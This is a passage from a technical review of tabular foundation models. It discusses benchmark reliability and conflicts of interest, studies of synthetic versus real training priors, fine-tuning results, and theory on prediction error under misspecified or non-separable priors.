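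In finance, Huang's earnings test found TabFM more accurate than the tree-based models. The test covers a single forecasting problem, so it can't support a general ranking, but it has an advantage over the public benchmarks because the model's developers had no reason to tune their design to it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The people who run the main benchmark also build some of the models it evaluates. *TabPFN-3.5* lists five of TabArena's seven original authors as contributors, including Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and Prior Labs co-founder Frank Hutter. A sixth, David Holzmüller, co-developed TabICLv2, and the seventh worked at Amazon, which makes Mitra and AutoGluon. According to TabArena's page, Purucker was still updating the public leaderboard in August 2026.

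The results may still be right. The code, the stored results and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each dataset are public, and the paper predates TabPFN-3.5 by more than a year. But maintainers make many small decisions that affect ratings, such as which datasets are suitable and how much work goes into each model's software. According to the leaderboard's description, the maintainers optimise each model's pipeline, "where possible" with its developers. This is presumably always possible for a company whose staff maintain the benchmark.

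Amazon's and Prior Labs' ratings agree closely, but they aren't fully independent. Amazon scored its model against results stored on the public leaderboard, so both companies used many of the same runs. Their agreement confirms that the ratings were calculated correctly, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in how someone had originally run a rival's model.

Reusing benchmark datasets during development is a subtler problem, because developers can tailor a prior or an architecture to the tables without training on them. The TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 teams exclude 26 of TALENT's 300 datasets from their main comparison because developers had used them while building TabPFN v2 and TabICLv2. Tao and colleagues do the same, which is why so many results cover 274 datasets.

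TabArena has no equivalent rule, and nearly every developer has been reporting results on the same 51 datasets since 2025. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they developed Mitra-v2 against TabArena's protocol, and they use TALENT as a check. Mitra-v2 stays in the leading group on TALENT, although TabFM's rating is 24 points higher when both models use only the training rows as context. Amazon also confirmed its fine-tuning recipe on a held-out part of the data, which guards against settings that suit particular rows but probably not against settings that suit these datasets.

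Independent tests of the newest models are scarce. AIMultiple, a commercial research site, ran 13 models on 19 datasets with identical splits. LimiX-2 came first with 1,503 points, followed by Kumo Tabular (1,438), TabPFN-3.5 (1,363) and TabFM (1,325). The differences among the top five were not significant. All the boosted-tree models were below 700, so this test also supports the advantage over trees. (Its ratings have a different zero point from TabArena's, so only the gaps are comparable.)

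Mitra-v2 did much worse here, with 977 points, 348 fewer than TabFM. A gap that large would mean Mitra-v2 loses to TabFM 88% of the time, whereas Amazon reported a tie. The discrepancy may be because AIMultiple ran the model without the recommended fine-tuning. If so, the gap would show that a model's results depend heavily on how the testers run it.

Prior Labs' licence may slow independent testing by companies, because its ban on commercial use covers "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions", such as the tests a bank would want to run before choosing a supplier.

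Thinking mode, introduced with TabPFN-3 in May 2026, has the highest rating in the TabArena table, but outsiders can't examine it. It does extra computation on each new table. Prior Labs says it uses no language models, real data, internet search or any model other than TabPFN.

Thinking mode adds 44 points to TabPFN-3.5's score on the full benchmark, equivalent to a 56% win rate against the ordinary model. On the 15 larger datasets, it adds 201 points, equivalent to a 76% win rate. Outsiders can check these figures by sending tables to Prior Labs' paid service, but they can't check the company's statements about how the system processes those tables, or work out from a description when it is likely to fail.

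Such leads also don't last long. In May, *TabPFN-3* reported that its Thinking mode was more than 200 Elo points ahead of every model from outside Prior Labs. By September, the same system was rated 1,748, below TabFM and level with EXAONE Tabular, two models that anyone could download.

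## Which parts of the training data matter, and what real data adds

The models on a leaderboard differ in prior, network and training all at once, so their ratings can't show how much each contributes. To isolate the prior, researchers train copies of one network on tables from different generators, then test the copies on the same real datasets. Two groups did this in 2026 with nanoTabPFN, the small teaching version of TabPFN.

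### Making synthetic tables less tidy

*Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour et al., 2026) argues that most synthetic tables are too well behaved. Its generator, O'PRIOR, has three stages that can be switched on and off separately.

The first stage builds the causal graph. In its basic version, each table uses one family of functions, such as neural networks or decision trees. In the hybrid version, variables in the same graph can use different families.

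The second stage adds the flaws of real records. It gives some columns heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, as they are for hospital bills. It also adds near-copies of columns, measurement noise, outliers and wrong labels. Then it deletes values in one of three ways:

- Missing completely at random: every value in the column has the same chance of disappearing, as when a laboratory loses a blood sample.
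- Missing at random (a misleading name): the chance depends on another column, as when doctors skip the exercise test for older patients.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when heavy drinkers leave the question about alcohol blank.

For the exercise test, the probability of a gap would be

P(missing) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βz + b))

where z is the patient's age in standard deviations from the mean, β sets how much age matters, and b sets how common gaps are overall. With β = 2 and b = −1, a patient one standard deviation older than average has a 73% chance of a missing result, and a patient one standard deviation younger has a 5% chance. The third kind uses the same formula with the column's own value as z. TabPFN v2's generator produces only the first kind.

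The third stage creates mismatches between the context rows and the query rows. It can add a hidden factor that moves some features and the label together, rescale the features of the query rows, or let the process drift over time. It can also plant a shortcut, a column that tracks the label in the context rows but becomes unreliable in the query rows:

context rows: x = λy + ε

query rows: x = sρλy + ε

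Here y is the label, standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the context rows, and ε is noise. The factor λ sets the strength of the shortcut. In the query rows, ρ (between 0 and 1) weakens the shortcut, and s (1 or −1) reverses it when s = −1. With λ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and s = −1, a label one standard deviation above average gives a value of about 2 in a context row and about −1 in a query row. In hospital data, the column might be a ward number that is correlated with the disease until the hospital reorganises its wards.

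A network can't identify shortcut columns from the context rows, because a genuine strong predictor looks the same there. An ideal network under this prior would therefore give slightly less weight to every strong predictor. Suppose the label is yes or no, only one column is informative, and such columns reverse in one table out of five. The best prediction then gives 80% probability to the label the column indicates, even in the four tables where the column is perfectly reliable. Training on shortcuts should therefore lower accuracy somewhat on ordinary tables and raise it on shifted ones.

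### What each stage contributed

Bouadi and colleagues trained nanoTabPFN on 40,000 tables from each of nine versions of O'PRIOR and from three older generators. They tested the networks on 21 datasets from TabArena and 31 from OpenML-CC18, another public collection. The table shows most of the results. AUC is the area under the ROC curve. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and the version used here gives every class equal weight.

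| Training tables | TabArena AUC | TabArena F1 | CC18 AUC | CC18 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 generator | 0.576 | 0.372 | 0.519 | 0.311 |
| TabICL generator | 0.636 | 0.384 | 0.575 | 0.314 |
| TabICLv2 generator | 0.791 | 0.523 | 0.724 | 0.444 |
| Basic SCMs | 0.788 | 0.556 | 0.741 | 0.493 |
| Hybrid SCMs | 0.834 | 0.615 | 0.823 | 0.579 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs | 0.832 | 0.588 | 0.831 | 0.591 |
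| Basic SCMs, strong realism | 0.832 | 0.614 | 0.813 | 0.585 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs, strong realism | 0.830 | 0.614 | 0.801 | 0.540 |
| Basic SCMs, stress | 0.801 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.502 |
| Basic and hybrid SCMs, stress | 0.819 | 0.573 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| All stages, easy tables first | 0.819 | 0.583 | 0.825 | 0.569 |

Mixing function families within a graph gave the largest gain of any single change. Adding strong realism to basic SCMs helped almost as much, and more realism was better than less. But combining the two changes did no better than either alone.

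The paper concludes that mechanism diversity, realism and stress each contribute independently. The results support this only for additions to the basic SCMs. When the team started from basic and hybrid SCMs together, adding realism lowered four of the six reported scores (which include accuracy), and adding stress lowered all six. The team attributes the realism result to training on 40,000 tables, too few for a network to learn such a varied prior. This may be right, but they leave longer training to future work.

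For the stress stage, one would expect a small loss on benchmarks whose context and query rows come from the same process. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't fully capture what the stage is for. They did not test on shifted data, so whether planted shortcuts make a network more robust is still an open question.

The older generators are probably better than their scores indicate. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the network trained on TabPFN v1's tables had learned almost nothing useful for CC18. In the second 2026 study, *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues trained the same type of network on a public version of the TabPFN v1 prior and got an average AUC of about 0.857 on 16 TabArena datasets. The test datasets are not identical, but that can hardly explain a gap of 0.28. Türkmen and colleagues used 250,000 tables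 per prior, about six times as many as the O'PRIOR study, so the O'PRIOR results may mostly measure how quickly a small network learns from each generator. A mismatch in how the older tables were prepared could also explain the low scores.

A second experiment in the O'PRIOR paper supports the same conclusion. It used logistic regression to predict the labels of real datasets from each network's internal vectors. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, the O'PRIOR network's vectors gave 69% accuracy at the fifth of six layers. The TabICLv2 network's vectors gave 38%, about the same as an untrained network's. The fully trained TabICLv2 model is far better than that, so the comparison is weak evidence about which generator would produce the better model after a full training run.

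### Do synthetic tables have to look real?

Türkmen and colleagues compared eleven priors, nine synthetic and two built from real tables. All the training tables had up to 512 rows and 16 features. The differences in accuracy were much smaller than in the O'PRIOR study, as these examples show:

| Prior | Average AUC | Average rank (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| TICL (neural networks and Gaussian processes) | 0.866 | 2.9 |
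| TabICL, neural and tree-based SCMs | 0.865 | 2.7 |
| TabPFN v1, mixed functions | 0.857 | 5.5 |
| TabForestPFN, nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 7.0 |
| Real tables, random column as label | 0.844 | 7.3 |
| TabICL, tree-based SCMs only | 0.836 | 6.9 |
| Real tables, original label | 0.781 | 10.2 |

Results for the nine synthetic priors differed by at most 0.033. The choice of prior mattered much more on some datasets, such as one on complications after heart attacks, than on others. The comparison used each generator's default settings and left out the newest generators, including TabICLv2's.

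The team then asked whether the most realistic tables make the best training data. They described each prior by 15 statistics averaged over many tables, including the number of classes, how strongly features correlate, how heavy the features' tails are, and how well a linear model can separate the classes. Two priors count as similar if these averages are close.

A prior's similarity to real tables was a poor predictor of its performance. A neural-network prior based on TabPFN v1 was among the closest to the real tables but ranked in the middle. The nearest-neighbour prior from TabForestPFN was among the least similar to the others, yet it did as well as real tables with random labels. The clearest example is the two real-data priors, which use the same tables and have similar statistics but scored 0.844 and 0.781.

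The two differ only in which column the network has to predict. With the original label, the network always predicts the same column of a patient table, such as heart disease. With a random label, it may also have to predict blood pressure or smoking status. Türkmen and colleagues think this variety explains the gap. None of their 15 statistics would detect it, because an average over tables doesn't show how often the same problem repeats.

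Averages also miss interactions between features, such as a drug that helps only carriers of one gene. Some kinds of realism in a table have little to do with learning. A network could still learn a good general procedure from columns with slightly wrong proportions if the relationships between them were varied.

Bouadi and colleagues also measured realism by comparing O'PRIOR and TabICLv2 tables with four real datasets. They used the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match another. The score for individual columns is exp(−W), the score for correlations is exp(−5W), and the overall score is the square root of their product. O'PRIOR scored higher overall on all four datasets, for example 0.949 to 0.937 on a set of loan applications. Its tables matched the real correlations more closely, but TabICLv2 did better on individual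 columns. The overall ranking depends on the factor of 5, which the paper introduces to put both scores on a comparable range. Recalculating the scores from the published averages without this factor puts TabICLv2 ahead on all four datasets.

The shape of the training tables matters too. In a smaller test, Türkmen and colleagues varied the number of features in the training tables from 10 to 50. When the tables had 200 rows, more features usually made the network worse on real data. The network did best with 10 features and 500 rows. That setting had the feature-to-row ratio closest to that of the real datasets, but it also had the most rows, so the ratio may not be the reason.

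### Choosing a mixture

If no single statistic identifies a good prior, developers need another way to decide what to include. Zhang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the first Mitra model, all based on training a separate network on each candidate prior:

1. Performance: the network should predict well on real tables.
2. Diversity: the network should find new tables from its own prior hard to predict. If it scores almost perfectly, the prior keeps repeating a few easy patterns.
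3. Distinctiveness: networks trained on the priors already in the mixture should find the candidate's tables hard to predict.

For the third criterion, they look up the best score any network from the current mixture reaches on each candidate, and favour the candidate whose best score is lowest.

The second and third criteria would be useless without the first. A generator that assigned labels at random would look both diverse and distinctive, because its labels would be impossible to predict. Random forests came closest to this problem. The network trained on their tables had the lowest AUC on tables of the same kind (0.761) and also performed worst on real data.

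SCMs did best on real data by a wide margin, so the next step was to find what to add to them. The best tree-based prior on its own was a random forest whose splits the program draws directly, without fitting the trees to any data. But its tables were easy to predict. A network trained on them reached an AUC of 0.984 on new ones, and the network trained on SCM tables already reached 0.960. Extra trees, which choose their split points partly at random, did slightly worse alone, but SCM training prepared the network much less well for their tables, on which it reached only 0.751.

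The criteria therefore favour extra trees, and the ablation supports this by a small margin. With the rating for SCMs alone fixed at 1,000 Elo points, adding extra trees raised it to 1,063 and adding the directly drawn forest raised it to 1,058. The difference was clearer at the next step, where adding gradient boosting to SCMs and extra trees raised the rating to 1,076, while adding the directly drawn forest instead lowered it to 1,050.

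Zhang and colleagues trained their final model on a larger mixture than the one that scored best in this test. It adds decision trees and both kinds of random forest, and its rating of 1,062 is 14 points lower. They wanted a more complete set of tree-based priors and report that the larger mixture does better with few labelled rows. They ran the ablation on TabRepo, one of the benchmarks they later used to evaluate Mitra, so real data also guided the design of this synthetic prior.

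Mitra-v2 still mixes priors, but in different proportions. In the ablation of the first version, SCMs and tree-based priors each supplied half of the tables. Tao and colleagues now draw 35% from basic SCMs, 35% from a hybrid SCM and 6% from each of five tree-based generators. The hybrid SCM, a variant of O'PRIOR's, uses graphs of three to seven variables. Each variable depends on the one just before it and has a 40% chance of depending on each of those further back. Each variable is a list of numbers rather than a single number as in O'PRIOR.

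The training tables also grew, from 512 context rows and 16 features at most to 5,120 rows and 50 features. On TabArena classification, the rating rose from 1,350 to 1,756. Part of the rise is because the first version failed to run on 12 of the 38 datasets, but Mitra-v2 also had lower error on all 26 where both ran. The optimiser and the fine-tuning changed too, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the new prior. Tao and colleagues chose the proportions by hand and found that changing them made little difference to accuracy.

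The number of tables seems to matter less than their contents. Zhang and colleagues saw little improvement after about 37 million tables. Mitra-v2's classifier was trained on about 29 million, down from 45 million for its predecessor, and TabICLv2 on about 35 million, down from 83 million for TabICL.

### The network has to be able to use the prior

Both 2026 studies used one small network, so their rankings of priors may not hold for other networks. The ablations in the TabICLv2 paper are a good reason for caution. Qu and colleagues combined the old and new TabICL networks with the old and new priors, and scored the combinations on 60 real datasets with up to 2,048 training rows each.

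The new network trained on the old prior did worse than the original TabICL, and its loss on real data rose during the second half of training. The old network trained on the new prior only matched the original. Qu and colleagues suggest that the new network needs more varied tables to generalise, and that the old one has little capacity to exploit them.

Replacing the prior had the largest effect of all the components tested. Filtering out unpredictable tables gave a smaller gain. TabPFN v2's prior could not be tested because it had not been released.

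The paper also reports better results on large datasets after training on larger tables. In the first stage of training, every table had 1,024 rows. On real datasets with more than 10,000 rows, the resulting network had an average rank of 14.9, about the same as XGBoost. A second stage, with tables of up to 10,240 rows, improved the rank to 5.5, and a third, with up to 60,000, improved it to 4.7. The second stage took 2.5 GPU-days, compared with 20 for the first, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement from 14.9 to 5.5.

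### Pretraining on real tables

The most direct way to make training data realistic is to use real data. TabDPT, from Junwei Ma and colleagues, pretrains entirely on real data. Türkmen and colleagues modeled their real-data priors on TabDPT and Real-TabPFN. They collected datasets from the public repository OpenML, cleaned them and removed duplicates. For each training task, the program picks a dataset, chooses a label column, and splits the rows into context and query rows. Training then works as it does for synthetic tables.

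Real tables are scarce compared with synthetic ones, so the network sees each of them many times and can lower its loss by memorising them. Choosing a random column as the label reduces this problem, because one table then yields many prediction tasks. A table with 20 columns offers 20 possible labels, and for each label there are more than 500,000 ways to choose the features. Ma and others, cited by Türkmen and colleagues, found that a network can learn to generalise from a single real table in this way. But these tasks all share the same rows, so they are much less varied than the same number of tables from different sources.

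In the controlled comparison, real tables with random labels did slightly worse than most synthetic priors. The team had only a limited number of datasets, so a larger collection might do better. In Tao and colleagues' TabArena comparison, the tuned and ensembled version of TabDPT had a rating of 1,437, about level with the best boosted trees and 130 points below an untuned TabICLv2. It was 40 points ahead of TabICLv2 on regression, but with only 13 datasets that is well within the margin of error. The two models also have different networks, so neither gap between them measures the value of real data alone.

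Contamination is the main risk of training on real tables, and models trained only on synthetic tables avoid it. Benchmark datasets are public, and many circulate in several versions, so a model may have trained on rows it is later tested on. Türkmen and colleagues compared every training table with the test datasets by dimensions, hashes (short codes computed from the contents) and summary statistics. These checks catch copies and near-copies, but could miss a subset with rescaled columns.

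### Adding real tables at the end

An option that needs less compute is to pretrain on synthetic tables as usual and then continue for a while on real ones. Anurag Garg and colleagues introduced this in 2025 with Real-TabPFN, which starts from TabPFN v2, and RealTabPFN-2.5 applies it to the next version. The developers do the extra training once, and predictions take no longer than before.

According to Qu and colleagues, Garg's results indicate that the extra training improves TabPFN v2. But the gain can be small. In the TabBioMed comparison, RealTabPFN-2.5 ranked only slightly ahead of TabPFN-2.5.

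RealTabPFN-2.5 does have an advantage when labels are very scarce. It came first in a test with 16 labelled rows per table, and TabICLv2 came second. A better prior should help most with so few labels, but TabICLv2 may equally have lost because it never trained on tables that small. TabICLv2 was better on datasets with more than 20,000 rows.

Continued pretraining has the same contamination risk as TabDPT, and the risk is harder to assess because the gain is small enough that a few near-copies of benchmark tables could produce it. The extra training also makes the model's assumptions harder to state. A synthetic prior is a program that someone can read or at least run, whereas the final model's assumptions depend partly on which datasets were available.

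### Fine-tuning on the user's own table

Fine-tuning adapts the network to one table. At each step, the program splits the user's labelled rows into context and query rows and adjusts the weights as in pretraining. Mitra-v2 does this with eight copies of the network. If the clinic used it, each copy would train on about 262 of the 300 patients and use the other 38 to decide when to stop training. Every copy would then get all 300 patients as context for its predictions. Using all the labelled rows as context added about 11 Elo points on regression.

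How much fine-tuning helps depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues compared several models with and without fine-tuning on 137 classification datasets and 10 regression datasets. Every model also averaged its predictions over several versions of each table.

| Model and task | Elo without fine-tuning | Elo with fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra, classification | 1,046 | 1,136 | +90 |
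| Attic, classification | 1,037 | 1,128 | +91 |
| TabPFN v2, classification | 1,107 | 1,085 | −22 |
| Mitra, regression | 1,008 | 1,140 | +132 |
| TabPFN v2, regression | 1,090 | 1,023 | −67 |

Without fine-tuning, the first Mitra was behind TabPFN v2 on both tasks, so it needed fine-tuning to take first place in that paper. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the large gain. Mitra had trained on at most 16 features, so it had much to learn from wider tables, and its varied prior may have made it more adaptable. The second explanation looks weaker because Attic gained just as much with a prior that resembles SCMs plus decision trees, a narrower mixture than Mitra's.

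TabPFN v2 got worse, even though the team checked the procedure with the model's developers. Its average log loss on classification rose from 0.338 to 0.363. Overfitting could explain the increase, since a network that adapts to chance patterns in the labelled rows becomes too confident. Unsuitable settings could also have caused it.

The risk should be greatest for small tables, but fine-tuning can work there too. When Zhang and colleagues cut the context to a tenth of its size, leaving at most about 300 rows, fine-tuned Mitra still had a slightly higher AUC than TabPFN v2 (0.808 against 0.801). Mitra-v2's settings still limit fine-tuning to 50 steps and, for yes-or-no labels, use smaller adjustments if the table has 16,384 rows or fewer.

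Fine-tuning needs no outside data, so it doesn't add a contamination risk as long as it excludes the test rows. But with fine-tuning, Mitra-v2 takes minutes per table, while EXAONE Tabular, which doesn't update its weights, takes seconds and is about as accurate. A clinic would also have to store and maintain eight fine-tuned networks, and repeat the fine-tuning for its next table.

### Is a broad enough synthetic prior sufficient?

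Qu and colleagues believe that better priors and networks can replace real data. Their best evidence is TabICLv2, which was trained only on synthetic tables. With default settings, its TabArena rating is within a point of the rating RealTabPFN-2.5 gets after tuning and ensembling. Most of the models that have since overtaken both were also trained only on synthetic data. Models trained on real data have not kept the clear lead they should have if generators left out something essential about real tables.

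The opposing view is that real tables contain structure that nobody has thought to put into a generator. This is plainly true of column names, but the evidence is weaker for the numbers themselves. It consists mainly of the test with 16 rows and the gains from fine-tuning. Those gains could occur without any special structure in real tables, because a network trained only on narrow tables would also benefit from training on wide synthetic ones.

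A fair test of what real data adds would continue training two copies of the same pretrained network for equally long, one on real tables and the other on new synthetic tables of the same sizes. The comparisons described here all also change something else, such as the network, the amount of training or the variety of tasks.

For average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, the first view currently has better support. But broadening the prior does not always help. In the O'PRIOR study, realism added nothing to hybrid SCMs, Mitra's six-part mixture was slightly worse than its best three-part one, and a richer prior did not improve the old TabICL network. A developer who wants to cover more kinds of table probably also needs a network that can learn from the added variety and enough training for it to do so. A user whose tables all come from one source, such as a single laboratory instrument, may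 gain more from fine-tuning on those tables than from any extension of the general prior.

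## What theory says when the prior is wrong

Even a network that reached the lowest possible training loss would make mistakes on real tables. Theory can separate the causes of these mistakes and show which ones more data would fix.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the network gives the clinic's new patient a 70% probability of heart disease, when the true share among such patients is 40%. One possible cause is misspecification, which means that the prior contains no process like the one behind the clinic's records. Another is that the prior contains the process but produces it so rarely that the network trained on few such tables. The process may also be common in the prior, but 300 patients are too few to identify it.

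| Source of error | More context rows | More pretraining | A new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process outside the prior | Predictions settle on some process in the prior, so error usually remains | Little or no help | Can remove the error |
| True process in the prior but rare | Would help an exact Bayesian, but the network may not keep up | Helps slowly | Helps if it makes the process more common |
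| Context too small | Helps | No help | Helps if it favours processes like the true one |

Hülskamp and colleagues express this as a formula for a network's extra loss, compared with someone who knows the true process:

extra loss = coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real tasks that the prior could have produced.

- Coverage is the distance from the real labelling rules to the closest ones in the prior.
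- Amortisation error is the network's average distance from the exact Bayesian answer on tables from its own prior.
- Context error is what the exact answer still loses because the context is finite.
- Transport is positive if real tasks are mostly of the kinds that the network predicts badly.
- The off-support term covers tasks that the prior can't produce. It can even be negative, if the network happens to generalise well beyond its prior.

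Context error is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example with no features and a uniform prior over the rate of positives, the exact Bayesian prediction loses an average of 0.19 nats with no labelled rows, 0.07 with four and 0.02 with twenty. (A nat is the unit of the loss when the logarithm is natural.) Pretraining can't reduce these figures, because they are calculated for a perfect network.

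Even a perfect network needs more data to detect something the prior treats as rare, since the data have to outweigh its low prior probability. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) studied this with a network that predicts which columns affect a quantity. The evidence needed to detect a column's effect grows with log(1/ω), where ω is the prior weight of the structures that can use the column as the true process does. If ω falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, detection takes about twice as many rows, other things being equal.

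The hardest columns to detect were those that matter only through an interaction, like the drug that helps only carriers of one gene. When Luo gave such structures explicit weight in the prior, the detection rate rose from 6% to 36%. A larger network raised it to 52%, so part of the problem was probably poor approximation. Luo also shows that a low average loss over the prior doesn't guarantee correct selection for any one fixed process. The clinic's data come from a single process, so a low average loss gives the clinic only limited assurance.

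More pretraining helps little with inputs that are rare under the prior, because they contribute so little to the training loss. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size TabICLv2 networks separately and averaged their predictions. On 170 real classification datasets, the average had about 0.8% lower loss than a typical network. This gain was the same after each of three training stages, although the individual networks kept improving. Training therefore didn't remove the part of the error that differs between networks, which the researchers think comes mostly from these rare inputs.

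The networks also disagreed more on tables outside the prior. Two networks typically predicted different classes for 1.0% of rows on 30 TabArena datasets within the prior's limits, and for 2.2% on 38 BeyondArena datasets that were too large for the prior or had grouped or temporal splits. That difference could be due to chance, but a finer measure of disagreement, based on the predicted probabilities, was about four times as high on the BeyondArena datasets, a clearly significant difference. Disagreement could therefore serve as a warning sign, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the predictions are reliable.

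### What more rows do for a fixed network

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that if the true process is outside the prior, the exact Bayesian prediction converges, as the context grows, to that of the closest process inside the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This happened in an earlier example, where the true rate was 0.75 but the prediction approached 0.9. The proof requires a unique closest process and a prior that doesn't spread its probability too thinly.

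This result doesn't cover a network that receives more rows than it saw in pretraining, because nothing trained it to match the Bayesian answer there. TabPFN v1 trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. To explain why, Nagler treats the network as a fixed formula that turns a table into a prediction and splits its error in two:

error = (prediction − average prediction) + (average prediction − truth)

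The average is over all tables of the same size that the true process might have produced. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one such table to another. The second bracket is the bias, which is the same whichever table is drawn.

Variance disappears as the table grows if each row's influence shrinks fast enough. Nagler proves that a one-layer transformer with any fixed weights meets this condition, because attention averages over the rows, which limits each row's share. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n for n context rows, even if the true process is nothing like the prior.

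Bias is harder to remove. Suppose the risk of heart disease is 10% below age 50 and 40% above it, and a simple method predicts the risk at 48 from all patients between 43 and 53. If ages are evenly spread, 70% of these patients have the low risk and 30% the high one, so the prediction approaches 19%. A million patients would make the prediction more precise but no closer to 10%. To approach 10%, the method has to narrow its age window as the table grows.

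Nagler proves that any predictor whose bias vanishes for a rich enough set of processes must be local, meaning that in the limit, changing the labels of rows far from the query row doesn't affect the prediction. Ordinary attention doesn't meet this condition. If 1% of the context rows are close to the query row and have attention scores 8 points higher than the rest, the other 99% still receive about 3% of the total weight, whether there are a thousand rows or a million.

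Nagler checked this with TabPFN v1 on 500 simulated datasets, in which the probability of a positive label followed a sine wave in the sum of five features. The variance fell at the predicted rate. The squared bias fell up to about 1,000 context rows, the limit in pretraining, and then levelled off. Nagler then gave the network only the query row's nearest neighbours, with the formula setting their number at 22 out of 1,000 rows or 60 out of 10,000. With this change, the bias kept falling beyond 1,000 rows, and the variance was only slightly higher.

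The theory describes a single layer with fixed weights, though Nagler expects the main findings to hold for deeper networks. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 sharpen their attention as the table grows, which should make them more local. If the sharpening doubled the 8-point lead, the distant rows would keep only about 0.001% of the weight. The variance proof doesn't cover this design, and concentrating attention on fewer rows generally makes predictions noisier.

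### Learning from the query row's own features

Zhang and colleagues' introduction to TabPFN for statisticians gives the usual formula for what these networks approximate, which weights the processes by the context rows alone. Nagler noted in 2023 that this formula is correct only if the prior is separable, and called the alternative, in which the weights depend on more than the context rows, "unintuitive". In 2026, Kobialka, Nagler and two coauthors showed that current networks learn this alternative.

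A prior is separable if it independently draws the distribution of the features and the rule that produces labels from them. Under such a prior, knowing how the features are distributed gives no information about the rule. In a structural causal model, one graph determines both, so they are usually related.

Suppose Z2 = b × Z1 + noise, where Z1 and the noise both have variance 1. If the program picks Z2 as the label, the feature Z1 has variance 1, and the label has variance 1 given the feature. If it picks Z1 as the label, the feature has variance 1 + b², and the label has variance 1/(1 + b²) given the feature. With b = 2, these are 5 and 0.2. A high-variance feature therefore indicates a predictable label, even before any labels are seen. Kobialka and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with normal noise, where these two quantities always have the same product.

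Standardising the columns hides this clue, but mixed priors provide others. In TabICL's mixture of neural and tree-based models, for example, features that look like tree outputs suggest that the labels come from trees too. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a mixture of two separable priors is separable only if the two share the same prior over feature distributions or the same prior over labelling rules.

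Under a non-separable prior, the query row's features are also evidence about the process. Suppose a prior contains two equally likely processes with one yes-or-no feature, which has no effect on the label in either:

- Process A: the feature is 1 with probability 0.5, and the label is positive with probability 0.5.
- Process B: the feature is 1 with probability 0.9, and the label is positive with probability 0.8.

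With no context rows, the usual formula predicts 0.65 for every query row. But a query row with feature 1 is more likely to come from B, so the correct prediction is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.69. For a query row with feature 0, the correct prediction is 0.55.

The general formula for the gap is

correct prediction − usual formula = Cov(p(y | x), p(x)) ÷ m(x)

Here p(y | x) is the label probability under a process, p(x) is the probability of the query row's features under the same process, and m(x) is the average of p(x). The covariance and the average are taken over all processes, weighted by how well they explain the context. For feature 1 in the example, the covariance is 0.03 and the average is 0.7, so the gap is 0.04. The gap is positive if the processes that make these features likely also make the label likely.

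Kobialka and colleagues tested whether networks learn this correction. They built a prior with two classes whose rows cluster around two unknown centres, so that they could calculate both the usual and the corrected predictions exactly. Suppose class 0 is centred on 0 and class 1 is equally likely to be centred on 1, 2, 3 or 4. For a query row at 1, the usual formula gives class 1 a probability of 35%. The correct figure is 68%, because a row would seldom appear at 1 unless class 1 were centred there. A small TabICL network trained on this prior closely followed the correct prediction. Its error would have looked about 95 times as large if measured against the usual formula.

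The gap normally shrinks as the context grows, because a few hundred labelled rows reveal much more about the process than one extra row of features.

### Good features, bad labels

Non-separability has another effect, which more rows do not remove. Suppose that in the real data the feature is 1 half the time and the label is positive with probability 0.8. The prior still contains only A and B, so it contains the right feature rate and the right label probability, but never together. Each process has a cost per row, which is the average drop in the log probability of the data compared with the truth:

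| | Feature rate | Label probability | Feature cost | Label cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Process A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Process B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Bayesian weighting depends on how well A and B fit the whole row, although only their fit to the label matters for prediction. Each row favours A by 0.32 nats on average, so after 20 rows the expected log odds are 6.4, or about 580 to 1 for A. Leaving aside the query row, the prediction for a typical table moves from 0.65 with no context to 0.51 after 10 rows and 0.50 after 20, away from the true value of 0.8. About one in eight tables would still favour B after 20 rows, but hardly any would after 200. Strong prior odds for B only delay the shift to A. If B were a million times as likely as A beforehand, the two would be equally likely after about 43 rows.

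A separable prior with the same ingredients would also contain the combination of a 0.5 feature rate and a 0.8 label probability, so the prediction would approach 0.8. Kobialka and colleagues prove that, in the limit, any separable prior gives the best label predictions available among its processes, while a non-separable one can do arbitrarily worse. In Hülskamp and colleagues' formula, the A and B example has no coverage error because the prior contains the right labelling rule. The loss of 0.19 nats appears in the off-support term.

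This could matter for real tables, which usually have many feature columns and only one label, so the fit to the features may easily dominate the comparison between processes. But commercial priors contain far more than two processes, and some of them may fit both the features and the labels well. Kobialka and colleagues say they don't know whether full-scale networks suffer from the problem. Finding out would require retraining one on a separable version of its prior.

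*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in networks that estimate treatment effects. A prior that differs from the true process can systematically distort the estimates, which the paper calls prior-induced confounding bias.

### Feature attributions and tests of Bayesian behaviour

Analysts often use partial dependence plots or SHAP to see which features a prediction depends on. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. With A and B and no context, both methods would show that the feature matters, since the prediction rises from 0.55 to 0.69 when the feature changes from 0 to 1. But the feature has no effect on the label in either process and only helps to identify which process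 is at work.

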